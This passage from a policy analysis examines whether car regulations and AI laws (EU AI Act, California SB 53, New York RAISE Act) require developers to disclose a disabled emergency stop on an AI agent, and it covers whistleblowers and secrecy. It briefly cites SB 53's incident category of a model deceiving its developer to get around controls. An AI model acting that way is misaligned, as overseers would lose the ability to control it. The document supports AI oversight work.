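A law or contract can require a developer to disclose four things about a stop.

| Duty | When it applies | What the payment agent's developer might have to report |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the stop | Before sale | One press of the red button cuts off every copy within five seconds |
| Declare what turns it off | Before sale | The detector is off during the overnight batch |
| Report a later change | After the change | On day 30, an engineer switched the program that revokes credentials from "live" to "simulate" |
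| Report harm | After an accident | A clerk pressed the button, and the payments continued |

An accurate description of the emergency stop can still leave out the hours when the stop is off, and a description that is true on the day of sale can be false a month later. A harm report comes only after the stop has failed to protect someone. So only a declaration of what turns the stop off, or a notice of a later change, can reveal before an accident that the stop has been disabled.

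Both duties depend on the developer's honesty, and a developer that secretly disables a stop may lie about it too. But the duties make suppression riskier. If nobody asked about the second set of bank credentials, the developer can claim the subject never came up. If an employee had to sign a list of every route to the bank, leaving the credentials off made the list a false statement, which is easier to prove than a motive. The employee might also refuse to sign a false list.

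A developer should have to notify customers when it changes any item listed in its pre-sale declaration, such as the threshold, the operating modes or the "live" setting. A duty to report every change would send customers too many notices about trivial matters such as dashboard colours, while a duty to report only "material" changes would let the developer decide which changes count.

### Three rules for cars

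#### Emission controls

A US regulation, 40 CFR 86.1844-01, requires a carmaker applying for an emissions certificate to list every "auxiliary emission control device" in the design. Such a device, which can be as little as a few lines of software, is any part of the design that senses something, such as temperature or speed, in order to activate, modulate, delay or deactivate any part of the emission controls.

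The carmaker has to state what each device senses and controls. If a device makes the emission controls less effective, the carmaker must also justify it in detail and explain why it isn't an illegal defeat device. Volkswagen did not include its cheating software among the devices it disclosed.

The definition would suit an emergency stop well because it covers delaying or partly weakening the stop as well as switching it off. Applying it to the payment agent would produce a list like this one.

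| What the software senses | Effect on the stop | Justification the developer might offer |
|---|---|---|
| The time of day | The detector is off from midnight to 5 a.m. | The overnight batch contains only payments that a clerk has approved |
| The length of the queue | Halt orders wait up to ten minutes | None; the developer should fix this |
| A suspicion score below 0.99 | The detector lets the payment through | Test results showing how many frauds it misses at this threshold |

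An auditor could check the justification for each item on the list. Anything unlisted that weakened the stop would itself be a violation, and the auditor wouldn't have to prove that the developer meant to deceive anyone.

The Clean Air Act sets a maximum civil penalty of $25,000 for each car sold without a valid certificate, and inflation adjustments had raised this to $59,114 by 2025. Even at the original figure, Volkswagen could have faced penalties of up to $14.6 billion for its 585,000 American cars. A penalty per car grows with the number of people affected. A similar penalty of $25,000 per copy could cost the payment agent's developer up to $50 million for disabling the stop on all 2,000 copies.

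After certification, a carmaker also has to notify the EPA of relevant changes to cars still in production. The Act bans anyone from knowingly disabling an emission control on cars already sold, so a manufacturer can't legally do it with a software update.

#### Required safety equipment

Under a separate federal law, 49 U.S.C. 30122, manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses may not "knowingly make inoperative" any device that a car has in order to comply with a federal safety standard. They may do so only if they reasonably believe that nobody will use the car while the device is off, apart from testing during maintenance or repair. In 2025, the maximum penalty was $27,874 per violation and about $139 million for a related series of violations.

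This ban didn't protect Elaine Herzberg in 2018, because Volvo hadn't installed its braking system to comply with a federal standard. Uber could also have argued that it wasn't one of the five kinds of company the ban covers, since it was modifying its own test cars.

The ban still doesn't clearly cover automatic braking. Cars don't have to meet the federal standard for it until 2029 at the earliest, so a manufacturer can argue that the systems on today's cars weren't installed to comply with an applicable standard. After the deadline, a company on the list that switched off the required braking would break the law, even if nobody had crashed.

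The law forbids the act but doesn't require anyone to report it. A different rule partly fills this gap by requiring manufacturers to notify the regulator within five working days of determining that a car has a safety-related defect. Tesla's 2021 recall notice was one such notification. But a manufacturer that disabled braking on purpose would be unlikely to call its own decision a defect.

#### Safety information in the United Kingdom

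Under section 24 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company in the scheme for self-driving vehicles commits an offence if it gives the authorities false or misleading safety information, or withholds safety information that it has to provide. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 years under section 25 for an aggravated offence, when somebody dies or suffers serious injury. Prosecutors can also charge responsible individuals, who, unlike a company, can be imprisoned.

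If a developer told the authorities that its car would brake for pedestrians but didn't mention a one-second delay, it could be guilty of the offence even if the car never crashed. The detailed rules for authorised vehicles determine whether it would also have to report a delay it added later. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the government planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027. The offences will have little practical effect until companies join the scheme.

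### What the AI laws require

#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act contains a version of all four duties for high-risk systems, although only two of them mention anything like a stop. Before sale, the developer must write technical documentation that includes an assessment of the human oversight measures. The customer's instructions must describe those measures. The developer must also record relevant changes over the system's life in the documentation and keep it up to date.

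But the documentation stays with the developer until an authority asks for it. If the developer of the hiring agent disconnected the stop button on day 30 and recorded the change accurately, it would satisfy this duty, even though its customers would still be pressing a button that no longer worked.

Article 20 is more useful. A developer that has reason to consider its system in breach of the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The developer must also inform distributors and, where applicable, customers, as well as the authorities if the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. A missing stop button would put the hiring agent in breach, so the article in effect requires the developer to disclose that the button is missing. However, the article seems to be written for honest mistakes, since a developer that disabled the button deliberately would have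 to report its own misconduct while undoing it.

Developers have a separate timetable for reporting serious incidents. They normally have up to 15 days, but only 10 if somebody may have died because of the system, and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A disabled stop isn't a serious incident if nobody has needed it. None of these duties applies yet.

#### California's SB 53

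California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It uses the same size thresholds as the Illinois law. The framework must cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity and incident response. An emergency stop is not among those listed in the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws.

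An earlier version of the law came close to requiring developers to disclose that a stop had been disabled. In July 2025, the state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed making them disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), stresses that developers wouldn't have had to keep this ability. A company could have complied by disclosing that it could not shut the model down. The law that the governor signed in September doesn't include the disclosure requirement.

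As in Illinois, a developer that promises a stop in its framework and then disables it breaks the law, but it doesn't have to announce that it has done so. The law requires an announcement, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change to the framework document itself. This duty therefore covers an honest developer that updates the document when it disables the stop, but not one that changes only the software.

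The dishonest developer might later violate the ban on materially false or misleading statements, because any new claim to be following its framework would be false. It's less clear whether leaving an old promise on a website counts as a new statement. A developer can also defend a false statement as reasonable and made in good faith, though that would be hard for one that had disabled the stop itself.

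The disabled stop also wouldn't count as a "critical safety incident". Three of the law's four types require actual harm, such as an injury after a loss of control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It doesn't cover a developer that switches off the controls itself. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

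Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These could mention a disabled stop only if the company had assessed one. The penalty for failing to report, lying or ignoring the framework is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

#### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's SB 53 but sets a shorter reporting deadline. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), the 72 hours also start when a developer has reasonable grounds to believe that an incident has happened, so the developer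 can't wait until it is certain.

New York defines an incident much as California does, so its faster deadline doesn't help when a stop has been disabled but nobody has tried to use it. The 24-hour rule doesn't help either, since it applies only when a developer discovers an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

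New York has put more effort into oversight. DIGIT, a new office in the state's financial regulator, will run the scheme and can write further rules. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has also founded a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. On 17 November, the Attorney General announced a unit dedicated to enforcing AI law, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A reviewer reading a framework could at least ask whether the stop described in it still worked.

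Under New York's RAISE Act, a large developer's first violation can cost it as much as $1 million, and each later one as much as $3 million. Violations include failing to publish a required document or report an incident, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Infobae reports that Governor Kathy Hochul is considering adding kill switches to the rules. If she does, she could also require developers to report when one stops working.

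### Employees and contractors

When the law doesn't require a company to disclose a disabled stop, an employee may be the only source. An employee finally exposed Volkswagen's software. Somebody has to edit the setting that disables a stop, and others may notice fewer halts.

SB 53 protects some of these people. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Each director sees the reports every quarter, except any that accuse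 that director.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes the engineer who maintains the emergency stop, but not a sales manager who hears that the stop was disabled the day after a customer complained. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of law, but if disabling the stop was legal, there may be no violation to report.

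Contractors lost their protection as the bill went through the legislature. The July version covered contractors, organisations that help a developer assess catastrophic risk, and those organisations' staff, which would include many outside auditors. By September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the protections as covering employees. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The loss is serious for an emergency stop because an outside auditor is one of the few people likely to find that the stop doesn't work.

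EU law protects more people because the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of violations, and the directive covers contractors and former workers as well as employees. The directive would protect an engineer who left the hiring agent's developer and then reported the disconnected button, once the Act made disconnecting it a violation.

California's November recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. They would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The broader protection would do more to expose a disabled stop, because a contractor could speak up the day somebody disabled it, while the reporting deadline starts only after an incident.

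California Governor Gavin Newsom says the recommendations would also expand incident reporting. If legislators defined a failed or disabled stop as a reportable incident, the 48-hour deadline would be much more useful. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations by early December, and that Newsom planned an executive order to help agencies prepare for them. The order wouldn't create the new duties.

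### A stop disabled on day 30

Suppose a developer disables a stop 30 days after release, and nobody gets hurt. The table shows whether each set of rules would require the developer to tell anyone. For the car rules, the stop is an emission control or automatic braking.

| Rules | Must the developer tell anyone? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US emission rules | Yes, the EPA, for cars still in production; disabling the controls on sold cars is illegal | In force |
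| US ban on disabling safety equipment | No; it bans the act, and doesn't yet clearly cover automatic braking | In force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Possibly, depending on the detailed rules | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for a high-risk system that no longer complies: distributors and, where applicable, customers; sometimes the authorities | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
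| SB 53 | No, unless the developer also changes its published framework | In force |
| RAISE Act | Probably not, because no incident has happened | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| California's November recommendations | Unclear; it depends on what counts as an incident | Proposed |

The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't fill the gap, because its reporting duty also applies only once an incident has occurred. Whistleblower laws aren't in the table because they allow people to disclose a disabled stop but don't require the developer to do so.

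None of the AI laws in the table covers the payment agent, so none requires its developer to disclose that the stop has been disabled. Its customer therefore needs the duty in the contract. The contract could require the developer to declare everything that can weaken the stop, give notice before changing any of it, and pay a fixed sum per copy for each day it fails to do so.

But a contract can't protect everyone at risk. Suppliers who lose money when the agent pays a fraudster have no contract with its developer, and Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, had none with Uber. This is a reason to require disclosure by law for systems that can harm people outside the contract.

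### What developers disclose in practice

Voluntary disclosure is patchy. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information on each of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index. They found no public results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than of the model inside it.

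A pause or stop control was documented more often, for 20 of the 30. But a help page that shows a stop button fulfils only the duty to describe the stop. Customers can't learn from it when the button won't work or whether anything has changed since the developer wrote the page.

The later survey, *When Agents Act Unwatched*, found a clear description of recovery in only two of 63 public artifacts, so even a customer who knows a stop exists will rarely know what state the stop leaves behind.

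Neither survey measured how many developers had disabled a stop or told their customers about it. Public documents would be a poor way to find out, since developers with more to hide would publish less. A survey could still record which developers publish a dated history of changes to their stops, which makes them easier to check.

### Secrecy and disclosure to a regulator

Developers have a legitimate security reason not to publish everything about a stop. If the payment agent's developer announced that the detector was off until Monday, fraudsters would know when to send false invoices. Publishing the detector's threshold would help them design payments that stay below it, even when the detector is on.

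But silence leaves the customer unprotected. Suppose there is one attempted fraud a day and the detector is off. Without a warning, the customer loses money to every attempt. Each day 1,000 payments go to recently changed accounts, and these include 90% of frauds. With a private warning, the customer could hold these payments and telephone each supplier before releasing them. If the calls always exposed the fraud, only one attempt in ten would succeed. A public warning would then be worse for this customer than silence only if the number of attempts rose more than tenfold.

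This estimate favors disclosure because it ignores the possibility that fraudsters might switch to accounts that hadn't changed. At three minutes each, the calls would also take 50 hours of work a day, so the customer could keep them up only briefly. A customer who couldn't respond would gain nothing from a public warning and might be worse off.

Trade secrets are a weaker argument for silence. A threshold or a detector's design may be valuable to a competitor, but the fact that a stop is off is mostly embarrassing to the developer. A notice can state which stop is affected, when it was disabled, what protection has replaced it and when it will return, without revealing how the detector works. SB 53 similarly lets a developer redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely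 can, and keep the full text for five years.

Telling only a regulator would keep the information from most attackers. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from January 2027 it will publish only yearly summaries with the companies' names removed. A customer couldn't tell from a summary whether its own agent was involved.

Secrecy from customers makes sense when the danger is a catastrophic attack and warning thousands of them would amount to a public announcement. In the payment agent's case, secrecy would cost the customer money. If the regulator took 30 days to act, the customer would lose money to 30 frauds, compared with about three if it had received a private warning on the first day.

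A regulator also has to read the reports and be able to judge them. In the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the choices California has to make early, and say the state needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. If each state receives only part of the information, two regulators might each treat the same disabled stop as an isolated mistake. New York's regulator may pass incident reports to other government bodies, and Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential AI reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

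For most agents, the developer should notify the regulator and its customers at the same time, and tell the public once the stop works again or customers have had time to protect themselves. Security researchers often disclose software flaws in a similar way. The notice to the regulator could include the stop's threshold and the reason for the change, while customers would receive only what they need to protect themselves. Customers shouldn't have to rely on the developer to notify them. If changing the stop's settings requires the customer's signature, or triggers an automatic alert from its log, the customer will learn that the stop has been disabled even if the developer doesn't tell them.
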